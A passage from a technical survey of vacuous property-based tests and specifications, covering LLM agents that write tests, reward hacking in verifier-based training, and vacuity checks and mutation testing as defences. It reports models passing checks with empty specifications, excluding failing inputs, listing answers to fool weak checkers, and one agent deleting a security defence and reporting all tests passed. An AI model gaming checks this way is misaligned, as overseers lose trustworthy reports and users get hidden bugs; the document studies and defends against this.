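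Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by planting known bugs in a set of programs, rewarding an agent for passing property-based tests, and counting how often its preconditions and generators exclude the inputs that expose the bugs. Repeating the training without the discard limits would show whether the limits reduce the number of hidden bugs or only change how the agent hides them.

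## Evidence from language models that write tests and specifications

Researchers have studied language models that write property-based tests and language models that write formal specifications, which are statements that a program verifier tries to prove. The studies of property-based tests bear directly on discards because the models choose their own preconditions and generators, but those models were asked to find bugs and were not rewarded for passing. The studies of formal specifications are only an analogue because no library generates or discards inputs. However, training in those studies does reward passing the verifier, and a precondition that excludes every input makes the proof trivial.

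### How Agentic-PBT revises a failing test

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* introduced Agentic-PBT, a long prompt for the coding agent Claude Code, in October 2025. The agent identifies the code to test, reads the source and documentation, and proposes properties that the code is supposed to have. It then writes Hypothesis tests, runs them, sorts the failures, and writes a report on each one it classifies as a bug.

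When a test fails, the agent checks whether a short script can reproduce the failure, whether the input is realistic, whether the function's callers would ever pass such an input, and whether the code or its documentation promises the property. If the agent decides that the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. The prompt suggests doing this with a bound on the generator, a filter or `assume()`.

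Suppose a function should accept any integer but crashes on negative ones. An agent that finds no caller passing a negative number may conclude that negative numbers are invalid and exclude them from its tests. That would prevent a false alarm if negative numbers really were invalid, but here it hides a bug. The discard count may not reveal the exclusion, because the agent could use `integers(min_value=0)`, which discards nothing, instead of `assume(n >= 0)`, which would discard about half of all test cases.

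The prompt favors generators that miss some valid inputs over ones that let in invalid inputs. This makes sense for a tool that sends bug reports to other people, because an invalid input can produce a false report that a maintainer has to read and reject, and the developers wanted to reduce false alarms at every step. A generator that misses a valid input creates no work for the maintainer, but it may miss a bug.

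The prompt does include a warning against needless restrictions, such as a maximum list length that the code doesn't require, and it ends with the reminder that one real bug is worth more than 100 passing tests. But it has no step in which the agent checks which other inputs a new restriction excludes.

### Real bugs and false alarms in Python packages

The developers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a language model had scored highest, and judged that 28 described real bugs (56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%).

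The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.31. The agent has to make much the same judgement alone as it works, so it probably dismisses some real bugs as well as reporting some false ones. Reviewers can't tell from the reports how often it dismisses real bugs, because those bugs are never reported.

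In 147 of the modules the agent reported no bugs. The prompt requires only the number of properties tested and a statement that they all passed in that case, so a test that passed at the first attempt would look the same as one that passed after three rounds of narrowing.

Sometimes the agent should have narrowed a test and didn't. One of its reports concerned a function in the package python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter by any of three methods. The report includes this test, slightly shortened here:

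```python
@given(integers(min_value=1583, max_value=4099))
def test_easter_date_invariants(year):
    for method in [1, 2, 3]:
        try:
            easter_date = easter.easter(year, method)
            assert easter_date.month in [3, 4]
            assert easter_date.weekday() == 6
        except Exception:
            pass
```

The last assertion requires Easter to fall on a Sunday. According to the report, the test fails for 2480 because method 1 gives a Friday. The maintainers replied that the Friday result was intended, since the methods use different calendars. Restricting the Sunday check to the other methods would have been correct.

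The test as printed also can't fail for any year, because its last two lines catch every exception, including failed assertions. The agent must have seen the wrong weekday some other way, perhaps in an earlier version of the test. If it had kept this version and reported no bug, the result would have been 100 passing cases and no discards.

In another report, the test's whole check is inside an `if`, which Hypothesis also doesn't count as a precondition. The test requires two different lists to have different hashes (short codes calculated from their contents) and does nothing when they are equal. Skipping equal lists is harmless because they should have equal hashes, and the test exposed a real fault that gave every list the same hash. The paper prints five of the agent's reports in full. Two of their tests restrict the check in ways that Hypothesis can't count, and none uses `assume()`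 or a filter.

### Ten programs and 180 bug reports

In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues published a study of whether such tools work beyond Python libraries. They chose two programs from each of five domains:

| Domain | Programs | What the generator has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | JAX, PyTorch | Python values, mostly arrays of numbers |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB | queries |
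| System software | OpenSSH, cronie | configuration files |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang | C and C++ programs |
| Servers for language models | vLLM, SGLang | Python values, prompts and settings |

For the databases, system software and compilers, the researchers supplied a harness, a short piece of code that runs the program and returns its output. The agent wrote the generators, properties and checks. In each session it tested one feature, such as a database function.

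The study first compared Agentic-PBT with PropTest-AI, a tool that asks a model for tests of a documented function but never runs or revises them. Both used Claude Opus 5 on 30 features of each program. The researchers then ran all the tests for longer and examined 30 distinct failures from each tool. Nine of Agentic-PBT's failures were real, compared with four of PropTest-AI's. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the tools, but most failures from each were false alarms. The main argument for letting an agent revise tests is that it would send maintainers many false reports if it trusted every failure.

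In a larger bug hunt, Agentic-PBT tested 742 features and the researchers reported 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The remaining 65 were new and spread over all ten programs, and maintainers have fixed 23 of them.

Few reports were rejected, partly because Naziri and colleagues read every candidate before reporting it. A language model had already sorted the failures and removed those it labeled false alarms. The researchers did not review the removed failures, so it is unknown how many were real bugs.

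Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it reaches a strict enough check. Tests that ran the same programs on the same inputs but checked little would have missed most of the bugs.

Naziri and colleagues also describe one case in which the agent narrowed a test to exclude inputs that had failed. The agent found that the PyTorch function `ifftshift`, which rearranges the parts of an array, failed when a call named no dimensions to rearrange. It reported the failure, but the final version of its test no longer generates such calls. Someone who kept only the test file would have a passing test that avoids a known failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend that tools of this kind record the inputs they exclude. They give no count of other such cases.

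### Properties written before the agent reads the code

Agentic-PBT infers which inputs are valid mostly from the code and its documentation. This is risky if the code accepts or rejects the wrong inputs. If a faulty check rejects a valid input, an agent may conclude that the input is invalid and add a precondition that discards it, so the test misses the fault.

In *Spec-Driven PBT*, from November 2026, the agent first reads only the requirements document and writes properties in plain language. It then reads the code to look for inputs that might break them. It may add properties at this stage, but it may not use the code to decide what is correct. The researchers compared this method with a version of Agentic-PBT that was given only the code. Both used Claude Opus 5 to test 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents.

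One application, for sharing photos, was required to make a follow of a public account take effect immediately. The agent wrote a test that put two accounts through one of six histories, such as an earlier follow or a block, before one followed the other. The follow took effect immediately after five of the histories. In the sixth, one account asked to follow the other while it was private, and the private account then became public. A new attempt to follow it still returned "pending".

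The code returns the status of any existing request without checking whether the account is now public. An agent that learned the rules from this code might well assume that "pending" is the intended answer. It could then delete that history from the test's list of six, and the test would pass with no discards.

A reviewing model, which was not told which method produced each test, attributed 126 bugs to the new method and 113 to the version that read only the code. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 70 bugs appeared in both sets. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidate bugs by hand and judged them all to be real defects.

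False alarms were rare. The reviewing model could not connect 11 of the new method's 204 failing tests to a bug, or 7 of the other method's 193. The agents may have judged failures well, but an agent that narrowed every doubtful test would also produce few false alarms. Counting missed bugs would help distinguish these explanations, but the 25 applications came with no complete list of their bugs.

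A second experiment did have such a list, because it used PBTBench, a benchmark of 100 problems with 365 bugs planted in Python libraries. A test counted only if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the correct one. The new method found 88% of the bugs and the other found 85%, while 23 bugs went undetected by both. A miss could result from a narrow generator, but also from a weak check or from not testing the faulty function.

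Both prompts suggest filters and `assume()` after a false alarm, but they differ on passing tests. The prompt that starts from the requirements states no preference for incomplete generators and includes a warning that a passing test does not end the search. It also forbids the agent to alter the application to see how sensitive the tests are, so the agent cannot plant a fault to check that a passing test can fail. The reviewing model assessed the range of inputs only for failing tests. With the code-only method, 87% of the tests revealed no bug, and the study did not examine whether they could have.

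### Preconditions on the program's own response

Three of the tests printed in these papers discard a case because of what the program does with it:

| Program | Precondition | Fault that the test can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | `assume(r.ok)`: the server accepted the query | the server rejects a valid query |
| Clang | `assume(r.compiled)`: the compiler accepted the program | the compiler rejects a valid program |
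| An events application | `assume(response.status_code == 302)`: the registration succeeded | the form refuses a valid username |

Naziri and colleagues point out this blind spot in the PostgreSQL and Clang tests. The version of Agentic-PBT that read only the code wrote the test for the events application, which is one of the 25 applications in *Spec-Driven PBT*.

Hypothesis's health check almost never fires at an acceptance rate of 50%, so PostgreSQL could wrongly reject half of the generated queries and the test would still finish normally. Replacing `assume(r.ok)` with `assert r.ok` would catch these wrong rejections, but any mistake in the generator would then produce a false alarm, and generating valid database queries is hard. The agent used `assume`, the option that its prompt recommends.

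In the events application, the precondition is part of the property. The test checks that if the form accepts a username, the application stores that exact username. A refused registration doesn't contradict this, so discarding it is correct. Wrongful refusals need a separate test.

All three tests found faults despite their preconditions. The PostgreSQL test found that a function for picking the nth row of a group sometimes returned an empty value instead of the right one. In the events application, the form checked a username as the user had typed it, but the application converted some characters before storing it, so the user could no longer log in.

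The Clang test has a second precondition whose effect can be calculated. The test checks two compiler functions that round a memory address up or down to a multiple of a power of two. Clang's manual allows a result inside the array or exactly one place past its end. The test discards any result past the end, including the one place the manual allows, because the generated program reads the value at the rounded address, and reading past the end is invalid.

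If every choice in the generator is equally likely, this condition discards about 20% of the cases. In about a third of those, or roughly 7% of all cases, the result is exactly one place past the end, which the manual permits. The condition is there for a good reason, and the discard rate is far too low to trigger a warning, but detecting a compiler fault that appeared only at the end of an array would still require another test.

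Agents also write tests to check that a program rejects invalid inputs, which a precondition would otherwise discard. In a sample of 500 of Agentic-PBT's 2,622 tests, weighted to represent the full set, Naziri and colleagues found that 6.1% mainly checked for such rejection.

### Vacuous specifications in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a program verifier built in. This example from *SpecRL* is the start of a method, which is roughly a function, that should return the largest number in an array:

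```dafny
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, here that the array is not empty. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, here that the result m must be at least as large as every number in the array. Together they form the same kind of implication as a property with a precondition.

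Either the `requires` or the `ensures` line can make the specification empty. `requires false` makes it vacuously true, as the previous section explained. Every output meets `ensures true`, so the method may return anything. An `assume` statement can also make a proof empty, because the verifier accepts the assumed condition without proof. After `assume false`, the verifier can prove anything, since every conclusion follows from a contradiction. Hypothesis's `assume()` instead tests the condition and discards the case if it is false.

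*SpecRL* trains a model to write specifications for existing programs. The model earns 0.05 points for output that contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 more if the verifier proves it. Without a safeguard, the empty specification `ensures true` would therefore earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Training compares several attempts at the same program and reinforces those that score above average, so it would push the model towards empty specifications.

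This is why *SpecRL* gives such specifications no points. It applies the same penalty to any `assume` statement and to any change to the program.

The remaining 0.50 points depend on how many wrong answers the specification rules out. The researchers run the program on real inputs, then replace each correct output with a wrong one. The next table compares the specification above with a stronger one, which drops the `requires` line and adds that if the array isn't empty, the result must be a number from it.

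| Input | Wrong output | Does the specification above reject it? | Does the stronger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | no | yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | no | yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| empty array | 99 | no | no |

In the last row, the `requires` line excludes the empty array, so the specification allows any output for it, and *SpecRL* counts this against the model. In property-based testing, Hypothesis would discard the empty array and leave it out of the result. A precondition that excludes too much therefore lowers the score under *SpecRL*, even if it isn't literally `false`.

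A safeguard that checked only for the word "false" would miss some vacuous specifications. For example, the condition `requires a.Length < 0` also excludes every array, since no array has a negative length, but a specification with this condition would still receive 0.50 points for compiling and passing verification.

The researchers tested the effect of each part of the reward by removing it from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the points for rejecting wrong outputs, the average share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. When they instead removed the points for verification, the share rose to 29.4%, but the verifier could prove fewer of the specifications than before any reinforcement learning. A specification can reject more wrong outputs by also rejecting right ones, so a model can easily raise this score without writing better specifications unless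 it also has to prove them.

These experiments left the zero-point rules in place. They don't show how often the model would have written `requires false` without them.

### Weak checks that came with the task

A model can also exploit a weak specification written by someone else. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. A program scored 1 point if the verifier proved it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It scored 0 if it changed the `requires` or `ensures` lines, contained `assume false` or switched off the verifier.

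The model's average score on 265 tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then looked at the programs it had written for five of these tasks, saved at regular intervals during training, and found that the model was often avoiding the work.

The specification for one task, a packing problem, required only that the answer not be negative. The model returned 0, which the verifier correctly accepted. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a helper function in the specification that already calculated it. Tan also saw the model drift towards programs that only compiled, which earned 0.1 points.

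None of these programs altered a precondition. The weakness was in the tasks, and its closest equivalent in property-based testing is a check so loose that wrong programs pass it. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

Tan used a language model to filter out trivial tasks and those whose specifications were unfaithful or revealed too much. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. In a new training run on these, the score peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The remaining tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the lower scores don't measure how much the model had cheated before. Tan later let the model retry after reading the verifier's errors, and deducted 0.5 points from programs that changed the specification or bypassed the verifier. Such programs had previously scored the same as ones that didn't compile.

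Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested more directly whether a weak checker causes this behaviour. They gave models descriptions of trains, told them which ones go east, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A checker that tests only whether the rule gives the right answer for each listed train will also accept a list of individual answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east".

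To catch such lists, the researchers checked each rule again after renaming all the trains, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 84 at its highest. The researchers then trained two copies of the same model, one scored by the weak checker and the other by a checker that used renamed trains. Only the copy scored by the weak checker increasingly passed by listing names.

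This is the best evidence here that the checker can cause the shortcut, since the two copies differed only in the checker. A list of train names resembles a precondition such as `assume(n != 50 and n != 100)`, which lists specific failing inputs instead of describing the valid ones. But the models in this experiment wrote rules and could not exclude a train from the check.

### Training on property-based tests

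At least one project has used property-based tests as a training reward. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write code for 12 little-known Python libraries. A program earned partial credit for running and for returning the right type of value. Its main score reached the maximum of 1 only if it also passed a set of property-based tests.

The model couldn't narrow these tests because a separate program generated them from the libraries' type annotations, which specify the types of value each function takes and returns. The tests check, for example, whether the output has the right type and shape and whether the same input always gives the same output. A function that consistently returns the wrong numbers in the right shape could pass many of them.

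Kadam rechecked the passing solutions by comparing their outputs with those of reference solutions. They agreed in 91.2% of cases overall. Agreement was 95.4% for single library calls and 76.6% for complete programs, the hardest level.

Training does not seem to have caused most of this gap, since the tests appear to be too lenient for both the trained and untrained models. Kadam also scored the models on tasks from the libraries' own tutorials, comparing outputs with a reference instead of using the property-based tests. The trained model's success rate fell from 61.4% to 51.8%, and the untrained model's fell proportionally more, from 28.5% to 21.4%.

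### Tests that contradict the task

A coding agent has the strongest reason to cheat when it cannot pass the tests honestly. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in software projects, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so that no correct program would pass.

In one case, an agent was asked to preserve a defence against attackers who take over a user's session, but its test required the defence to be absent. The agent deleted the line that provided the defence and reported that all tests passed.

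SpecGuard looks for conflicts between the description and the tests before an agent starts work. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Another model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects them to the specification. Lean then checks whether the specification fails at least one test. If it does, this proves that no program can satisfy both the specification and the tests.

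With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57% of the conflicts and proved 51%. It wrongly reported no conflict for 8% and reached no conclusion for the rest. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether a task was consistent, it missed 40% of the conflicts. SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6% of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the direct question. The proofs depend on an accurate translation into Lean. The researchers inspected 60 translations behind successful proofs and found 52 faithful.

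SpecGuard would not detect a vacuous test, because it protects an agent from overly strict tests by proving that they conflict with the specification, and a test that checks nothing is compatible with every specification. It would also miss a test whose precondition excludes the failing inputs, since both a correct program and the faulty one pass it.

Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a rate of 81% on their altered SWE-bench tasks, which no honest program can pass. The figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work. It also doesn't measure how often tests pass vacuously, and it excludes honest mistakes, such as a bad precondition that an agent adds in good faith.

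### Missing measurements

Mo and colleagues come closest to measuring a discard rate for tests written by a language model, but they deliberately chose properties with demanding preconditions, so the rate for typical tests is unknown. None of the studies above reports how often an agent's revision excluded inputs that would have exposed a real bug.

The ten-program study provides most of the material needed to determine whether the `ifftshift` test was a rare slip or a common result of revising tests after failures. The researchers have published the tests, and each of the 65 new confirmed bugs has an input that exposes it. For each bug, someone could check whether the final test can still generate that input and, if it can't, whether a precondition, a filter or the generator excludes it. This check would miss bugs that the agent dismissed without a report. To find those, a researcher would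 have to go through the agent's discarded failures, or plant bugs in advance and see which ones the agent dismisses.

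## Detecting vacuous passes by altering the property or the program

A programmer who doubts a passing test can change the property or the program in a way that ought to make the test fail, then run it again. If the test still passes, the original pass was no evidence about the part that changed.

### Vacuity detection in model checking

The first method comes from model checking. A model checker takes a mathematical model of a system, often a hardware design, and works out whether every possible run of it satisfies a formula. The usual example is "every request is eventually acknowledged", or

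always (request ⇒ eventually acknowledged)

If the system never sends a request, the formula is true and the model checker reports success, even if the part that sends acknowledgements is broken. The same happens with a Dafny specification whose precondition is "false".

Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced an automatic check for this in 1997. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, quotes their finding that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. The 20% figure covers first runs at one company, not finished designs.

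Kupferman and Vardi later gave a more general definition, in which a formula that holds is vacuous if some part of it can be replaced with anything without changing the result. For an implication, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is "always true" for the "if" part and "always false" for the conclusion. If the formula still holds after one of these replacements, it holds with any replacement for that part. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe this as looking for properties that still hold when made stricter.

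The request formula has two such replacements:

| System | Conclusion replaced with "false": no request ever occurs | Request replaced with "true": acknowledgements never stop coming | Vacuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no requests and no acknowledgements | holds | fails | yes |
| Sends requests, and acknowledges constantly whether asked or not | fails | holds | yes |
| Acknowledges each request once, and may go quiet | fails | fails | no |

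The second system might be faulty, or its designers might have wanted a constant signal. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman note that users find some vacuity warnings highly informative and others meaningless.

Some current verifiers have such checks built in. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes those in a verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). In one example, a rule calls the functions `deposit` and `transfer` with the same payment attached. `deposit` always fails if the payment is zero and `transfer` always fails if it isn't, so no execution reaches the assertion, although each line of the rule looks reasonable. A separate check finds assertions that are true whatever the rule assumes, such as one that a square is at least zero.

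### Replacing the conclusion with "false"

A property-based test has the form pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)), so the equivalent change is to replace P with "false" and rerun the test. The altered test should fail as soon as an input reaches the check, so if it passes, no input did.

Take a function that adds hyphens to an ISBN, the 13-digit number that identifies a book. The last digit is a check digit, calculated from the other 12.

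```python
@given(text())
def test_isbn(code):
    if not is_valid_isbn(code):
        return
    assert remove_hyphens(add_hyphens(code)) == code
```

The generator `text()` produces arbitrary text, which is practically never a valid ISBN. Every test case returns early, and Hypothesis reports 100 passing cases and no invalid ones. Changing the last line to `assert False` makes no difference to the result, so the comparison never ran. The remedy is a generator that builds valid numbers:

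```python
isbns = integers(0, 10**9 - 1).map(
    lambda n: add_check_digit(f"978{n:09}"))
```

With `@given(isbns)`, the altered test fails on its first input, as it should.

If the programmer had written `assume(is_valid_isbn(code))` instead of the early return, Hypothesis would have raised an error on its own. Substituting `assert False` is most useful for restrictions that the library doesn't count. For example, it exposes the Easter test from the previous section, which still passes because the line that catches every exception also catches `assert False`.

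In an assertion of the form `assert not p or q`, only the conclusion, q, should be replaced, because replacing the whole assertion would make the test fail even if p were never true. The failure also has to come from the planted line, since a health check or an `Unsatisfiable` error shows nearly the opposite. On a CI server, editing the last line changes the inputs unless both versions have the same `@seed`.

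The method takes little compute. At an acceptance rate of p, the altered test generates 1/p inputs on average before it fails, a hundredth of what an ordinary run generates.

Changing a test's last line to `assert False` detects only tests in which no check ran. The `paginate` test discards every multiple of 50, but with this change it still fails on the first valid number, such as 7, just as a sound test would. The method also misses tests that reach the check once in a hundred cases, because one valid case is enough to make the altered test fail.

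The other replacement from model checking works better here. It replaces the precondition with "true", which amounts to deleting the `assume` line. The `paginate` test then fails in most runs, and in the smallest failing case 50 records go in and none come out. The division test also fails, on a zero divisor. A tool can't determine which of the two failures is a bug, so a reviewer has to decide.

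Deleting the precondition does nothing if the restriction is in the generator, as in the version of the `paginate` test that builds only numbers that are not multiples of 50. Detecting such a restriction takes a different generator, a coverage requirement or a change to the program.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing alters the program and leaves the test unchanged. A tool makes many mutants, for example by deleting a line or replacing `<=` with `<`, and runs the tests on each. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if no test kills it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. In a survey that Hill quotes, Kupferman considers altering the formula and altering the system to be essentially the same check.

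Suppose the faulty `paginate` looks like this:

```python
def paginate(records, size):
    pages = [records[i:i + size]
             for i in range(0, len(records), size)]
    if len(records) % size == 0:
        pages.pop()
    return pages
```

Whoever wrote the `if` expected an empty page at the end whenever the records fill their pages exactly. There is no such page, so `pages.pop()` deletes 50 records. The table shows the results of running the test with the precondition `n % 50 != 0` on five mutants.

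| Change to the program | Numbers of records for which the result changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | all | killed |
| the step in `range` becomes `size + 1` | almost all above 50 | killed |
| the end of `range` becomes `len(records) - 1` | 1, 51, 101, … | killed in 87% of runs |
| the end of `range` becomes `len(records) + 1` | 50, 100, 150, … | survives every run |
| `pages.pop()` becomes `pass` | 50, 100, 150, … | survives every run |

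Both surviving mutants happen to fix the function. Mutation tools don't check whether a change adds or removes a bug, so a mutant of a faulty program can be correct. The test passes with or without the bug because it never tries an input on which the two versions differ. The list of survivors shows that the test passes whether or not `pages.pop()` runs, and that line is the bug. The result would be the same if the generator avoided multiples of 50, since mutation testing doesn't depend on how the test excludes inputs.

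Mutating the program can also detect vacuous passes caused by preconditions that call the program. A test that assumes the page lengths add up to n, and then asserts the same thing, discards every input for which a mutant gets the total wrong, so its assertion can't kill any mutant.

*Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell*, from June 2026, is one sign that coding agents are drawing programmers to the method. In it, a developer says that Claude writes so much code that confidence in the code has fallen, and that Claude often ignores instructions about testing or writes useless tests.

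Ordinary mutation tools change code without reference to the property. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) describes mutants that call the original function and then change its output to violate the property. These mutants are good for checking whether the assertion is strict enough. But if a mutant spoils every output, any valid input will kill it, so the `paginate` test would get a perfect score despite its precondition. To expose the precondition, the mutant has to return wrong outputs only for the excluded inputs. Keles and colleagues write the mutants for Etna by hand, which lets them ensure that each one violates some part of the specification. A reviewer could also write mutants by hand for the inputs that a test seems to avoid.

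### Property-based tests and unit tests compared

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) used mutation testing to evaluate the test suites of 40 projects. They found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test.

Unit tests found more mutants in total than property-based tests, presumably because projects have so many more unit tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), citing the study's detailed results, reports that unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 detected mutants and property-based tests found 467. Unit tests found more in 32 of the 40 projects, property-based tests found more in six, and two were ties. Only about 15% of the mutants were found by both, so the unit tests missed roughly half of those that the property-based tests found.

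Ravi and Coblenz report that 76% of the mutants found by property-based tests were detected within the first 20 inputs, and Canedo reports 96% within the first 350. Running a test for longer therefore adds little in most cases. The 1,610 mutants include only those that some test detected, so the totals don't show how many survived because of a narrow precondition or generator.

Results for automatically written properties depend on the programs being tested. Bauer and colleagues compared EvoSuite-PBT with two other test-writing tools. On the benchmark of arithmetic methods, all three tools reached almost the same mutants, but EvoSuite-PBT killed more of them. On the Java projects, EvoSuite-PBT did worse than both of the other tools.

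### Vacuous checks on the work of AI agents

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, apply these ideas to gates, the programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They call a gate vacuous if it accepts work that is missing or empty.

One of their tasks was to repair a set of accounts. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could finish the task by deleting all the transactions. The prompt forbade deleting any, but the gate didn't check for deletions. It now requires every transaction on a list of the originals to be present.

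Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched a document for citations to the law reports on its reference list, then looked each one up. When the researchers gave it an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", it found nothing to look up and accepted the document, because that series was not on the list. The search acts like a precondition that removes the failing inputs, since an invented citation is more likely than a real one to name an unlisted series. Even a document with many valid, properly checked citations could pass with the invented one included.

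Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own published catalogue by damaging finished work and checking whether the gates still accepted it. They count 47 defects and describe them all as vacuity, but in their breakdown only 34 were gates accepting bad work, 14 of them after an incomplete repair. In two others, the gate rejected good work, and in the remaining 11 it misreported a rejection as its own malfunction.

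They also searched their software's 2,811 test functions and found 14 that made assertions only about the items of a list that might be empty. Three were security tests, including one that checks that no tool accepts a file path. These still passed after the researchers removed every tool.

Hill's paper describes a verifier that should reject a bundle of evidence about AI agents if the headline numbers don't match the data. An outside engineer replaced the data file with the single word `null`, and the verifier compared the numbers with nothing, found no mismatch and accepted them. After fixing this, Hill deleted the verifier's 112 rejection statements one at a time and ran the tests after each deletion. Every test still passed for 75 of the deletions.

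Hill then fixed four more flaws, adding seven rejection statements, and repeated the experiment. The tests killed 39 of the 119 mutants, but the script reported that they had killed all 119. Two tests were already failing on the unaltered verifier, so every run failed and the script counted every mutant as killed. The script now runs only if all tests pass on the unaltered program.

Property-based tests can cause the same error even with that safeguard. At an acceptance rate of 20%, Hypothesis's health check fires in 23% of runs. A test with that rate may well pass on the original program and then "kill" about 23 of every 100 mutants without its assertion failing. Using a fixed seed and counting only assertion failures and crashes in the program avoids this. Hypothesis's database of saved failures should also be off, because otherwise Hypothesis will start testing each mutant with inputs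 that killed earlier ones.

### Expected values taken from the program

Canedo describes a fault in tests that vacuity detection can't find. It occurs when a test gets its expected answer from the program it is testing, so a mistake in the program changes both sides of the comparison.

In the example, an air traffic control simulator has aircraft waiting to land fly an oval called a holding pattern, whose width depends on the square of their speed. One mutant lowers the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which makes the oval 24% too narrow. The test allows an error of 6%, but it calculates the expected width by calling the simulator's function at the same wrong speed, so the two widths agree and the test passes.

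Replacing the comparison with "false" makes this test fail immediately, so it isn't vacuous by the usual definitions. Canedo points out that a vacuity check would therefore report no problem, but mutation testing reveals one. When Canedo took the expected width from the published flight procedure instead, the test killed 8 more of 46 mutants. The reverse change, making a sound test depend on the program, lost 4 of 19. Canedo had predicted each result, but all the measurements come from one system by one author.

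A generator can introduce the same dependence if it calls the program to set up a scenario. The PostgreSQL and Clang tests in the previous section have a related weakness, since they use the program's response to decide which inputs count.

### Surviving mutants, run time and real faults

A surviving mutant doesn't always indicate a bad test. If `len(records) % size == 0` becomes `len(records) % size <= 0`, the program behaves as before, because the remainder is never negative. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) follows the common practice of inspecting a sample of survivors by hand. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that treating a mutant as equivalent whenever the tests pass on it guarantees a perfect score, since it removes every survivor from the count.

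Other mutants change the program in ways the property doesn't cover. Suppose someone repairs `paginate` by deleting the `if` and the line below it. Changing the end of `range` to `len(records) + 1` then adds an empty page when the number of records is a multiple of 50. The pages still contain the right number of records, so the test passes on every input. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) leaves mutants like this out of the score. That is fair to the test, but users might object to an empty last page, and if they do, the property is too weak.

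A mutant can also survive by chance. The one that loses a record at 1, 51, 101 and so on survives 13% of runs with 100 valid cases, but only about one in 30,000 runs with 500. It makes sense to rerun the survivors with more cases before examining them.

Run time limits how much mutation testing is practical. Hill's script tested 143 mutants in 5 minutes 46 seconds, or about 2.4 seconds each. In a property-based test, testing can stop soon after the first failure if the mutant is killed, especially with shrinking turned off, but each survivor needs a full run. At an acceptance rate of 25%, a full run takes about 400 inputs, compared with four for the altered test that asserts "false". Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line. Some mutants loop forever, so Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend a time limit for each mutant and count any that exceed it as killed.

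Mutants don't always resemble real faults. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five programs, which linked 73% of them to common kinds of mutants and 17% to no mutant. Missing code is a particular difficulty because a tool can't alter a line that nobody wrote. Hill eventually reached a genuine score of 143 out of 143 by writing tests for each rejection statement. The same outside engineer then showed that the verifier accepted a bundle in which one file was only a link to data stored elsewhere, because it had no statement for rejecting such links.

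A high score means even less if someone has used the same mutants to improve the tests. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates, the gates rejected all 209 pieces of damaged work. But when the researchers tried new kinds of damage without changing the gates, such as a document with all its headings and no text beneath them, the gates accepted 23.3% of these. A coding agent that can see the mutants could tune its tests to them in the same way. The tests would then kill every mutant, while the precondition could still exclude the inputs that trigger a different kind of bug. Sion and April propose withholding the verifier's tests from the agent that writes the program and showing that agent only the inputs that fail.

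## Coverage requirements and independent control of the inputs

Mutation testing can reveal after a run that a test avoided some inputs. A programmer can also state before the run which inputs a test must include, so that the library warns or fails the test if they are missing. This helps only if whoever writes the requirement wants a thorough test, so with a coding agent it matters who controls the requirement.

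### cover and checkCoverage

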